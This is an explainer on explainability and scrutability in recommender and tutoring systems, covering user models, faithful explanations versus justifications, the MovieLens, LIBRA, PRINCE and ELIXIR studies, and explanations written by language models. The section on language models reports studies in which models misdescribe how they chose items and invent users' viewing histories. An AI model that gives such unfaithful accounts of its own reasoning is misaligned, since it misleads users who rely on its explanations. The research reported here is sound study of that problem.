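# Explainability and Scrutability in Recommender and Tutoring Systems

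## Two ways to open a recommender to its user

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a particular person, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop, posts in a feed, or the next exercise in an online course. It bases its recommendations on a record it keeps of that person. The person usually sees only the result, but explainability and scrutability let them see more. An explainable recommender gives its user a reason for a recommendation. A scrutable recommender lets its user examine what it has recorded or inferred about them, find out where that information came from, and correct it.

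Explainability and scrutability have separate histories, and a recommender can have either property without the other. Explanation goes back to early medical expert systems, which often showed users the internal rules behind a diagnosis (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*). Scrutability comes from research on user modelling and tutoring software. *Connectionist Recommendation in the Wild* (Pardos, Fan and Jiang, 2018) traces the term to Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney.

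### What a recommender holds about its user

A user model is whatever a system stores or infers about one person and uses to adapt to them. It can include the user's beliefs, preferences and other attributes (Kay, 2001, *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*). A model shown to the person it describes is usually called a profile. In a tutoring system, the user model is called a learner model and consists mainly of estimates of what the student knows. *Learner Control* (Kay) places it at the core of how teaching systems adapt. A learner model that students can see, and perhaps edit or dispute, is called an open learner model. Its purpose is to support learning and teaching, according to *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018).

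By convention, researchers in this field call the entries in a user model "beliefs". Each is a stored or inferred value that the system acts on, such as "fractions: 0.7" or "likes horror: yes".

Pardos and colleagues point out that if a tutoring system stores one number per skill, or a recommender runs on explicit rules, letting users see their model is mostly a policy decision and poses little technical difficulty. Most modern recommenders don't have such simple user models. Many rely on collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in many people's ratings or behaviour, without needing a description of the items. Depending on the method, the user model is a list of ratings or a list of learned numbers.

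A user can read a list of ratings line by line, but someone who has rated 400 films learns little from it because it doesn't summarize their tastes. The list is also awkward to correct. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) observe in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* that a person whose interests have changed would usually need to alter many ratings before the recommendations shifted much. Excluding a whole genre is especially cumbersome when the user can only delete items from the history and revise old ratings.

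Learned numbers are worse. In matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, the system gives each user a short list of numbers *p* and each film a list *q* of the same length, and predicts how much the user will like the film by multiplying the lists position by position and adding up:

score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit the ratings people have already given. It does not attach a meaning such as "horror" to position 1 or "slow films" to position 2. Rotating all the user lists and film lists together changes practically every number but leaves every score exactly the same. A user who learned that their third number was 0.83 would not know what it represented or what to change it to. Researchers have interpreted at least the most important of these hidden factors in some models, but Jannach and colleagues still describe the factors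 in general as uninterpreted.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty because they often don't store the attributes they infer as separate entries. Pardos and colleagues faced this problem with a course recommender at the University of California, Berkeley, built on the enrolment records of 108,033 undergraduates. They trained the network to predict both courses and the words most likely to appear in those courses' descriptions. For one third-year economics student, the top words included "analysis", "economics" and "estimation". The words give the student a partial view of the model, but they are a translation of what it has inferred, and the student cannot edit them.

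Another response is to replace the numbers with text. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) models each user with a natural-language profile that the user can read and rewrite, and that can be added to an existing collaborative filter. A readable profile may also reveal sensitive preferences to anyone else who sees it.

### Seven aims of explanation

People ask recommenders for explanations for different reasons. Tintarev and Masthoff's *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007) gives the standard list, which has seven possible advantages. Their later article, *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012), defines each in one line.

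| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | "Explain how the system works" |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help users decide well |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy the item |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use |
| Scrutability | "Allow users to tell the system it is wrong" |

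Some of these aims, such as effectiveness and persuasiveness, can conflict. To measure effectiveness, Tintarev and Masthoff use a procedure from earlier work in which a user rates a film after reading only the explanation, then watches it and rates it again. If the two ratings agree, the explanation gave an accurate idea of the film. If the first rating is much higher, the explanation made the film sound better than the user found it, which is bad for effectiveness but may be what a shop wants. Jannach and colleagues describe an experiment in which 105 people rated films in roughly this way, but saw trailers and full details instead of watching the films. The explanation that most inflated expectations just stated how many other users had given the film four stars or more.

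Satisfaction and effectiveness do not always increase together. When Tintarev and Masthoff tailored descriptions of films and cameras to the features each participant cared about, the descriptions became less effective, though they may have made people more satisfied. Transparency can raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence people have in the recommender's workings once they see them. Calling a recommender "well explained" therefore makes little sense without naming the aim. In the lecture *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, Tintarev (2023) gives "Transparent, not Scrutable" as one of the combinations a designer can end up with.

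An explanation can serve the other six aims just by being read, but to serve scrutability it must also let the user respond, and the system must use the response. Nunes and Jannach reviewed more than 200 papers on explanation and found only seven that focused on scrutability.

### Kay's broader sense of scrutability

In the list of seven aims, scrutability starts with an explanation. For example, the system explains that it chose a film because the user liked action films in the past, and the user replies that they no longer do. Kay's notion starts with the user model, including the reasons behind each belief in it, and doesn't depend on a particular recommendation.

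Kay illustrates it with an imaginary personalised newspaper called Mynews. A reader, Jane, wonders about a headline on a Flipper film. She should be able to look up the model's value for her interest in such films and the record of how that value arose. She might find that she had rated several Flipper films and other children's films about animals, nearly always highly, and that she had also ordered some from an online service that passes its data to the newspaper. If Jane bought those films for a niece, seeing that the model used her purchases would help her understand what went wrong, whereas the statement "interested in Flipper films" alone would only have puzzled her.

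Kay's main argument for this is that people should be able to feel in control. Someone who knows that a page has adapted to them will naturally wonder what a different reader would see and whether they are missing something. She also cites the 1995 European data protection directive, which entitled people to receive their data in an intelligible form and any available information about its source.

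Her early definition stressed examining the user model, and later work by her and others added the power to modify it. A fully scrutable system therefore lets users examine its model of them and the reasons behind it, and correct the model. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, part of the work from Sydney, extends scrutiny to the page that the model produced. *Scrutable AIED*, a handbook chapter on educational systems, ties scrutability to the effort a learner has to invest to understand even the aspects they care about, so the answers may not be visible at a glance.

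The literature does not use "scrutability" consistently. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses it for whether explanations correspond exactly to the recommendations, with no mention of correcting anything. *Audio Prototypical Network For Controllable Music Recommendation* (2025) uses the more usual meaning, a profile that people can understand and edit, and whose edits directly influence their recommendations. Two narrower terms are clearer. Inspectability is being able to see the model or the process, and control is being able to change the system's inputs, settings or beliefs. Either can exist without the other. For example, a "not interested" button with no further information gives users control but no inspectability, while the Berkeley keywords let users see the model or process but not change it.

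### Faithful explanations and justifications

The most familiar kind of explanation is cause-and-effect, which states which inputs or steps produced a particular recommendation. Pardos and colleagues give the example of a course that the system suggests because the student took Linear Algebra last semester. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what the system actually used. But the system may have picked the course for different reasons, and separate software may have looked for a presentable reason to show with it.

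Balog and colleagues distinguish an honest account of how a recommender selects items from a plausible description that may have no connection with the algorithm. Researchers call the second a justification. According to Balog and colleagues, many companies settle for justifications because the algorithm may be too complicated to put into words or the provider may want to protect it.

Jannach and colleagues distinguish white-box methods, which extract information from the model that made the recommendation, from black-box methods, which ignore that model and build an explanation from other data. For example, a shop using a black-box method might choose a product with a neural network, then search its sales records for a rule that fits the product, such as "customers who bought this also bought that", and show the rule to the customer. Even if the rule is true of the sales records, it played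 no part in choosing the product.

Fluent text makes the problem harder to notice. Much research trains software to write explanations that resemble customer reviews, and *FIRE* (2025) shows examples from Tripadvisor, Amazon and Yelp data in which these explanations are vague sentiment or generic praise unrelated to the model's decision. The usual scores measure overlap with the wording of a reference text, so an explanation can score well and still be wrong about the recommender. Asking users doesn't settle whether an explanation is accurate either. *Justification vs. Transparency* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes objective transparency, where the system reveals its actual mechanism, from the transparency that users perceive, which can be high even when the system hasn't revealed that mechanism.

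A justification can help a user choose an item even when it doesn't describe how the system selected it. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which could help someone decide what to watch even if the recommendation came from collaborative filtering, which takes no account of whether films are funny. But this explanation doesn't help the user correct the recommender, because a user who answers "I don't want comedies" is objecting to a factor the system didn't use.

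### One user, three ratings

The following example shows how explanation and scrutability differ even when both are faithful. A user has rated only three films, giving 5 out of 5 to the horror films *Alien* and *Halloween* and the family film *Paddington*. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so each rating counts as +2. The system is an item-based collaborative filter, which uses many other people's ratings to work out how similar each new film is to each film the user has rated. A new film's score is the sum of its similarities to the three rated films, each multiplied by 2.

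| New film | Similarity to *Alien* | Similarity to *Halloween* | Similarity to *Paddington* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Thing* | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| *Scream* | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.6 |
| *Chef* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The system recommends *The Thing* and adds "because you liked *Alien*". This explanation is true, since *Alien* contributes 1.6 of the recommended film's 2.4 points, while *Halloween* contributes 0.6 and *Paddington* 0.2. The *Alien* rating is also the only one whose deletion, by itself, would have put a different film on top. A counterfactual explanation names what would have had to differ for the recommendation to change. Ghazimatin's doctoral thesis develops a way to find such explanations among a user's own past actions.

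Suppose the same system also has a profile page that lists "likes horror", inferred from *Alien* and *Halloween*, and "likes family films", inferred from *Paddington*. If the user corrects a line, the system stops counting the ratings behind it. The user can act on the explanation, by changing the *Alien* rating, or on the profile, by correcting a line.

| What the user does | *The Thing* | *Scream* | *Chef* |
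|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **2.4** | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Lowers *Alien* from 5 to 4 | **1.6** | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Deletes the *Alien* rating | 0.8 | **1.4** | 1.0 |
| Corrects "likes horror" | 0.2 | 0 | **1.0** |

Suppose a user no longer likes horror. They read the explanation, delete *Alien*, and get *Scream*, another horror film. The explanation was accurate, but it explained only why one film was recommended, and the user wanted to change the preference behind several recommendations. Correcting "likes horror" does this in one step. The user could find the second horror film themselves among three ratings, but searching three hundred would take all evening.

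Suppose instead that a flatmate had rated *Alien* on the user's account. Then deleting that rating is the right correction, and switching off "likes horror" would also discard *Halloween*, which the user did enjoy. The beliefs in a profile may be more general than the error the user needs to correct.

An explanation concerns one past output and may offer the user nothing to change. If the system had written "because people with similar taste liked it", the explanation might have been just as faithful, but the user could not have edited other people's taste. A scrutable profile shows beliefs that keep shaping recommendations until someone corrects them, but it may not show which belief produced the item on the screen. After the horror correction, the user sees *Chef*, a comedy about a cook, at the top of the list and "likes family films" on the profile page, but cannot see that the two are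 connected through *Paddington* and a similarity of 0.5.

### Three questions for any such system

The example assumed that the line on the profile page controls the ratings the system counts. A designer could just as easily have the software write "likes horror" only as a summary, while the ranking used the ratings directly. The page would look identical, but if the user crossed out the line, the scores would stay at 2.4, 1.6 and 1.0. Three questions distinguish these cases, and they apply to explanations as well as profiles.

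1. **Is what the system shows what it uses?** This is the question of faithfulness. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) describes the accuracy of explanations in this respect as critical and underexplored. One simple test is to remove the thing that the system has named and see whether the recommendation moves, as it did with *Alien*.

2. **Can the user correct it?** Displaying a belief is one piece of design work and accepting a correction is another. Amazon has combined them, with explanations of the form "Because you bought" and an option to stop using the purchase for recommendations, which suits someone who bought a gift. Whether people take up such an offer is a separate matter. In a survey that Jannach and colleagues report, more than 90% of participants knew that they could influence their Amazon recommendations somehow, 20% knew of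 the page with this feature, and about 8% had used it. Most found its meaning clear enough. Those who would not use it mentioned the effort, a lack of interest in recommendations, privacy, and a fear of damaging their profile irreversibly.

3. **Does a correction change later recommendations?** A correction to the user model that measurably does so is a consequential edit. Lowering *Alien* to 4 stars moved two of the scores and left the order of the films as it was, so a user looking at the list would have seen no effect at all. On real services the effect of feedback is often delayed as well, which makes it hard for anyone to tell whether it worked.

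On the third question, *SteerEval* (2026) notes that earlier work on written user profiles largely assumed that editing the text would update the recommendations. *SteerEval* is a framework for testing how far users can steer a recommender through such a profile.

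## MovieLens and the first experiments on explaining recommendations

The GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a website where people rate films and receive predictions of how they would rate others. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) used the site for one of the first experiments on explanation, reported in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. At the time, a collaborative filter usually showed its users only a predicted score. Some predictions are badly wrong because the ratings behind them are sparse and sometimes careless or out of date, and users can't tell which ones from the score alone. Herlocker and colleagues thought that people might accept this risk when choosing a film but would hesitate over something more expensive.

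### Three steps to explain

Herlocker and colleagues divided collaborative filtering into three steps, each of which an explanation could describe.

1. **Collecting ratings.** The user rates films they have seen. An explanation could state how many they have rated and whether that is enough for a good prediction.
2. **Finding similar users.** The system looks for "neighbours", people whose past ratings resemble the user's. An explanation could show how many it found and how closely they agree with the user.
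3. **Combining their ratings.** The system averages the neighbours' ratings of a new film, giving closer neighbours more weight. An explanation could show those ratings.

Suppose three neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 to the user, and gave a film 5, 4 and 2 stars. The prediction is

(0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 3.95 stars.

Working systems usually also adjust for people who rate everything high or low.

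An explanation can also skip these steps and point to the system's track record, or to outside evidence such as awards.

### Twenty-one displays

Herlocker and colleagues recruited 78 MovieLens users and asked them to imagine having seven dollars, a free evening and a film recommendation from MovieLens. Each participant saw 21 displays in random order, with the film's title disguised, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. Two displays gave no supporting data and served as a baseline. The table gives the average ratings for some of the displays.

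| What the display showed | Willingness to see the film |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, neutral and bad | 5.25 |
| How often MovieLens had been right for this user | 5.19 |
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, ungrouped | 5.09 |
| Similarity to other films the user had rated | 4.97 |
| A favourite actor or actress in the cast | 4.92 |
| No supporting data (two wordings) | 4.53 and 4.51 |
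| Graph of neighbours' ratings and their similarity to the user | 4.36 |
| Recommendation by film critics | 4.21 |
| Number of neighbours and their average correlation with the user | 4.08 |
| Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

Differences of a tenth or two of a point could easily be chance, but the explanations at the top of the table scored well above those at the bottom. Showing people the average rating from all users made them more than half a point less willing to see the movie than giving no explanation, so a badly chosen explanation can be worse than none.

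The display in second place was a single sentence about past accuracy, with no information about the film or how MovieLens had chosen it. Extra detail about the process often backfired. The winning chart left out how similar each neighbour was to the user, although the prediction depends on it. In the example above, the chart would show two good ratings and one bad one, but not that the neighbour who gave 5 stars counted almost twice as much as the one who gave 2. The graph that included similarity showed more of what the system uses, but it scored below the baseline.

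The participants in this experiment did not watch the film, so the scores measure how persuasive each display was. A display could score well by making people want to see a film they would dislike.

Herlocker and colleagues studied actual decisions in a follow-up field test with 210 MovieLens users. Some saw explanations with their predictions and others used the site without them. Participants then reported which films they had been to see and whether the films had been worth it. Of those who answered the exit survey question about explanations, 86% wanted MovieLens to add them, but the researchers could not show that explanations led to better choices of film. This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because friends, reviews and what is on nearby also influence people's choices, which would make a modest benefit hard to detect.

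### Informing or overselling

In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) measured more directly whether an explanation helps someone choose. In their test, which Tintarev and Masthoff later used, a user rates an item from the explanation alone and again after trying it. A higher first rating means the explanation led the user to overestimate the item. Bilgic and Mooney called the two possible goals of an explanation "satisfaction", meaning that users end up with things they like, and "promotion", meaning that they accept what the system offers.

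They ran the test with 34 people and 53 recommendations from LIBRA, a book recommender that combined collaborative filtering with the text of book descriptions. Participants first rated each book from the explanations alone, without its title or author. Reading all the books would have taken too long, so for the second rating they read the book's Amazon page instead. Each book came with three styles of explanation:

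- **Keywords:** words in the book's description that matched the user's profile, with the strength of each match.
- **Influence:** the books the user had rated that had most affected the recommendation. LIBRA calculated this by removing one rating at a time and scoring the new book again.
- **Neighbours:** the grouped bar chart that had come first at MovieLens.

| Style | Mean rating from the explanation | Mean rating after reading about the book | Correlation between the two |
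|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.34 |
| Influence | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| Neighbours | 4.49 | 3.75 | −0.02 |

The chart that had made people keenest to see a film made them overrate books by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. More damagingly, a participant who rated one book higher than another because of its chart was no more likely to prefer it afterwards. A likely reason is that a collaborative filter recommends items that the user's neighbours liked, so nearly every recommended item has a favourable chart, including the ones the user won't enjoy.

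The other two styles did better, but their matching averages overstate their accuracy. Individual participants still guessed too high or too low, and the errors cancelled out. A correlation of 0.34 is modest, and with 53 recommendations a correlation of 0.23 could be due to chance. The second rating is also an imperfect substitute for an opinion formed by reading the book, because an Amazon page is meant to sell it.

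Even so, the two experiments show fairly well what a reason can do for a user who has no means of correcting the system. It can help them judge the item in front of them. Someone who is tired of crime novels and sees that LIBRA matched "murder" and "detective" can turn the book down. The profile stays as it was, though, and the next recommendation may well be another crime novel. (Later experiments gave users controls as well as reasons.)

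The same explanation can also lead someone to a poor choice. A neighbour chart shows users that similar people liked the book, but users can't check whether those people are similar in the ways that matter for this choice, so they can only trust the chart or ignore it. A shop that tests its explanations only by how many people accept the recommendation would pick the neighbour chart, and its figures would not show whether those people had chosen well.

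### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now easily write a fluent reason for any recommendation, which makes it more important to distinguish informing users from persuading them. In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) call an explanation misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. They distinguish two kinds of inaccuracy. An explanation can get the facts wrong, for example by placing a film in the wrong city, or it can describe the film correctly but misstate why it was recommended, for example by crediting a spy plot that a collaborative filter doesn't use.

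*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) evaluates six systems that write explanations. Their text scored well on the usual measures of similarity to a reference text, but the evidence supported only 4% to 33% of the individual statements, depending on the system and data. A language model extracted the statements and may have introduced errors of its own.

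Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, examined whether language models faithfully explain their own recommendations. They gave four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, random ratings from imaginary groups of four people and asked each model to recommend ten items for the group and explain how it chose them. They then compared the recommendations with those produced by simple rules. With 25 items to choose from, Google's Gemma 3 described averaging the group's ratings in 74% of its explanations, but its recommendations more closely matched a rule that picks the items with the highest single rating from any group member. With more items to choose from, some models increasingly claimed to have balanced the ratings against diversity, although the items were anonymous and had no descriptions.

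Readers don't reliably prefer explanations that reflect how the recommender works. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) built a film recommender that is unusually easy to interpret. It treats each user as a mixture of five types of viewer, and each type has a predicted rating for every film. For someone who is 70% one type and 30% another, the prediction is a 70:30 average of the two types' ratings. The 326 participants were split into four groups, and each participant judged three recommended films. A language model wrote explanations for three of the groups. The first group's explanations were based on the viewer types and their weights. The second group's were based on films they had rated highly, which the recommender doesn't directly use when it scores a new film. The third group's combined the two, and the fourth group got no explanation.

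Participants rated the explanations based on their own films as more transparent than the ones based on the model. They agreed more strongly that they understood why the system had recommended the film and broadly how the system worked. The differences were small, and the faithful explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the language model not to mention the viewer types or the weights. A typical explanation was that *Forrest Gump* "blends an epic and emotional story". That sentence was based on how the model really worked, but a reader could not have learned anything about the model from it. None of the explanations changed how much people liked the look of the films, compared with the group that got no explanation.

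Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, found a larger gap. Their recommender follows links between films, so it might suggest *Dark Water* because the user watched *Interstellar* and both are dramas. In one condition, a language model put this path into words. In another, the model received only the film's title, a note that the user knew nothing about recommenders, and the goal of making the system more transparent. With no information about the user, it invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. The 216 participants rated these invented explanations highest of the five conditions, with an average of 3.63 out of 5, and rated those that restated the real path lowest, at 3.12.

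Length probably explains some of that gap, since participants tended to prefer longer explanations and the restated paths averaged about one sentence. Participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they had less chance of noticing that a history was made up. Of the six statements they rated, the one with the highest average, 3.78, was that the explanation would help them identify when the recommendations were wrong, which is close to scrutability. However, in four of the five conditions the language model had no information about how the recommender had chosen the film.

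*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports an experiment with 759 people in which generated explanations tailored to the user's context, including films they had seen, made them more inclined to watch a recommended film than generic explanations did. The experiment measured intention to watch, much as Herlocker and colleagues did in 2000, and did not establish whether the film was a good choice.

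That question is easier to settle when there is a right answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right roughly 70% of the time on these tasks, and most also saw an explanation of the prediction. Neutrally worded explanations made people follow the predictions more often than predictions alone did, but no style of explanation made their answers noticeably more accurate. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

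## Counterfactual explanations that name the user's own actions

Counterfactual explanations can extend LIBRA's removal test from single ratings to sets of past actions, by finding a set whose removal changes the recommendation. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that finds the smallest such set. In its example, an online shop recommends a backpack to someone who bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank. The explanation lists those three actions and what the top recommendation would have been without them, an iPad Air.

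PRINCE's explanations mention only the user's own actions. Other explanations for similar recommenders trace a path through other people, such as "you follow someone who bought an item in the same category". That can reveal a purchase the other person would rather keep private, and hiding their name doesn't help much if the user follows only a few people. Cutting those people out of the path would make the explanation unfaithful. The user's own actions are also the only data the user can change.

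### How PRINCE finds the smallest cause

PRINCE works with recommenders that store their data as a graph, a network of points joined by links. The points are users, items, reviews and categories. A link might record that a user rated an item or that an item belongs to a category, so each of a user's actions is a link leading out from that user.

The recommender scores items with personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google first used to rank web pages. It models a random walk through the graph that starts at the user. At each step, the walk has a 15% chance of jumping back to the user, and otherwise follows a link or moves to a similar point of the same type. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends at that item in the long run. The system recommends the highest-scoring item that the user hasn't already interacted with.

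The walker can reach a new item only by leaving the user through one of the user's actions, so the item's score is a sum with one contribution from each action. The walker can also return to the user and leave again through a different action, so deleting one action changes what the others contribute. Checking every set of deletions would take far too long, because a user with 50 actions has more than a quadrillion such sets.

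Ghazimatin and colleagues avoid this by calculating the contributions in a copy of the graph without any of the user's actions, where no walk can pass through the user again. They prove that after any set of deletions, each item's new score is the sum of its remaining contributions, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every item. A shared factor can't change which of two items is ahead, so PRINCE only has to compare the sums:

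1. Take a rival item from near the top of the user's recommendations.
2. For each action, subtract its contribution to the rival from its contribution to the recommended item.
3. Delete actions, starting with the largest difference, until the rival is ahead.
4. Repeat for the other rivals and keep the smallest set of deletions.

Here is a simplified example with three actions, leaving out the shared factor.

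| Action | Contribution to the recommended item | Contribution to the rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.15 |

Deleting the first action leaves the recommended item at 0.30 and the rival at 0.40, so the first action alone is the explanation. Deleting only the second leaves the recommended item ahead, 0.40 to 0.30, and deleting only the third widens its lead.

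A simpler method deletes the actions that contribute most to the recommended item, but some of those actions may support the rival item almost as strongly. For one Amazon customer whose top recommendation was a baby stroller, the simpler method started by deleting a high rating for men's hair paste and needed five deletions. PRINCE needed to delete only a high rating for a storage unit in the baby category.

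PRINCE finds a smallest set of user actions whose deletion would put one of the rival items first, if any such set exists. This guarantee covers only the top recommendation, and only in recommenders that score items with personalized PageRank.

### Explanation sizes and user ratings

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested PRINCE on data from 500 Amazon users and 500 users of Goodreads, a site where people rate and review books. Each user had between 10 and 100 actions. The average explanation size depended on how many top recommendations the search included as candidates to replace the original one.

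| Recommendations considered | Actions per explanation, Amazon | Actions per explanation, Goodreads |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 5.09 | 2.05 |
| Top 5 | 3.41 | 1.66 |
| Top 10 | 2.66 | 1.43 |
| Top 20 | 1.80 | 1.11 |

With the top 5, the simpler method needed 4.62 actions on Amazon and 2.19 on Goodreads. The table also shows that "the cause" of a recommendation depends partly on how many rivals the designer allowed, a setting the user never sees. Depending on that number, an Amazon customer might get an explanation with five actions or with two.

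The researchers then ran two surveys on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 500 workers compared explanations based on the user's own actions with explanations based on paths through other users and items. Seventy percent found the user's own actions more useful, and about 75% had privacy concerns about appearing in explanations shown to others. When asked which type mattered more to them personally, 61% chose their own actions. But the researchers had described that type as the one that lets users control their recommendations, which may have swayed the answers.

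In the second survey, workers imagined being the customer and rated 200 explanations of each type from 1 (not useful) to 3 (completely useful). PRINCE averaged 1.91 and the paths 1.78, a small difference. The 18 PRINCE explanations with three actions averaged 2.21, compared with 1.87 for the 154 with one. The sample of 18 is small, but it suggests that the shortest explanation isn't necessarily the most useful.

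Nobody in either survey deleted an action and looked at the new recommendations. The paper calls PRINCE's explanations "scrutable" because they are counterfactual. In a later doctoral thesis, Ghazimatin called them "faithful" instead, a word that fits the evidence better.

### When the cause is not a mistake

An accurate list of causes can still be a poor guide to what the user should change, partly because the smallest set may not be unique. If the differences in the example had been +0.25, +0.20 and −0.30, deleting either the first or the second action would have put the rival ahead, but PRINCE would report only the first. Ghazimatin and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several smallest sets and say this isn't a concern. That is reasonable if the aim is to give one true reason, but a user who wants to correct the system might be willing to give up the second action and not the first,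 and wouldn't learn that this was an option.

The user may also not want to take back the action. Deleting a rating makes sense if it was an error, like the flatmate's rating of *Alien*, but the Amazon customer who rated the storage unit highly presumably meant it. Deleting that rating would remove the stroller from first place, but it would discard true information about the customer. The new top recommendation would be a Google Chromecast, a device for streaming video to a television, which they may not want either.

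Deleting an action can also affect the rest of the list. Tan, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, put a "revoke" button next to the past actions that an explanation names. Their method looks for a small set of actions whose deletion removes the unwanted item and keeps as many of the other recommendations as possible. They measure side effects with an accuracy score, which is the number of unwanted items that disappeared divided by the number of items that either disappeared or were unwanted. If a user wants to remove one film and revoking an action removes it along with three others, the accuracy is 1 in 4.

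Tan and colleagues also propose explaining how a user's action will affect future recommendations. When a user likes a video, the system lists the items the like will add, and the user can stop it from counting. Users could then catch an unwanted effect before it happens, whereas PRINCE can only explain a recommendation they have already received.

### ELIXIR: judging what two items have in common

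*ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) lets users object to a reason for a recommendation without deleting anything from their history. In its example, a system recommends *Fight Club* to Alice and explains it with three films she liked: *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt; *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending; and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. Alice loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence. She liked *Pulp Fiction* for its cast and dark comedy.

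If Alice deletes *Pulp Fiction*, the system loses a film she liked. If she dislikes *Fight Club*, the system doesn't learn which part of it put her off. She could fill in a form about actors, plots and violence, but few people would bother. ELIXIR shows her *Fight Club* next to each of the three films and asks whether she likes what the two have in common. She can say yes to the first two pairs and no to the one with *Pulp Fiction*.

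The system learns from these answers in four steps.

ELIXIR uses the same kind of graph recommender as PRINCE and pairs a recommendation with the items in the user's history that contributed most to it. This only approximates PRINCE, because removing those items might not change the recommendation, and even if it did, removing fewer might be enough.

A user can judge only a tiny fraction of all possible pairs, so ELIXIR extends each answer to similar pairs. It describes each item with a list of 20 learned numbers and combines the two lists in a judged pair into one. It then finds the ten items closest to that combined list and applies the user's answer to pairs made from them. A "no" to *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* can therefore count against pairs of similar films.

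**Learning a shift.** The system looks for one list of 20 numbers, *w*, to add to every item's list for this user. It tries to make pairs the user liked more similar and pairs they disliked less similar. It does this by making the following quantity as small as possible:

average of [answer × (old similarity − new similarity)] + γ × (size of *w*)²

The answer is +1 for a like and −1 for a dislike. The quantity falls when the new similarity is higher than the old one after a like, or lower after a dislike. The last term discourages drastic changes, and γ controls its strength.

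ELIXIR then recommends again by moving the walker through the graph using the new similarities. In its experiments, the walker followed a similarity link 90% of the time when it didn't jump back to the user, so changing the similarities could have a large effect.

The following made-up example uses two numbers per film instead of 20. The first stands for violence and the second for Brad Pitt, although the real numbers have no such labels. The shift for Alice is (−0.5, +0.5).

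| Film | Original numbers | Numbers for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| *Fight Club* | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| *Pulp Fiction* | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| *Seven Years in Tibet* | (0, 2) | (−0.5, 2.5) |

ELIXIR measures similarity by the angle between two lists, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. *Fight Club* starts with a similarity of 0.71 to each of the other two films. After the shift, its similarity drops to 0.60 for *Pulp Fiction* and rises to 0.87 for *Seven Years in Tibet*. The next film the system finds for Alice is more likely to feature Brad Pitt and less likely to be violent, and *Pulp Fiction* is still in her history.

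### What the ELIXIR study found

Ghazimatin and Saha Roy recruited 25 master's students in computer science and ran the study once with films and once with books. Each student named 50 films they liked and received 30 recommendations. They rated each recommendation and judged ten pairs that included it, five with explanation items and five with the least similar items in their history. The system then learned from different parts of this feedback, and the students rated the new recommendations without knowing in advance what those would be. The table shows how many of the top five recommendations they liked, on average.

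| What the system learned from | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the recommendations only | 37% | 34% |
| One explanation pair per recommendation | 59% | 53% |
| Five explanation pairs per recommendation | 51% | 60% |
| Five pairs with the least similar items | 50% | 50% |

Judging even one pair per recommendation worked much better than rating each recommendation once, though both required the same number of answers. Few studies of explanations collect people's corrections and then have the same people rate the next recommendations.

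It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. With films, five pairs of items unrelated to the explanation worked almost as well as five related pairs, though the related pairs had a bigger advantage with books. Asking people what they like about the overlap between two items may provide good information whether or not one item explains the other.

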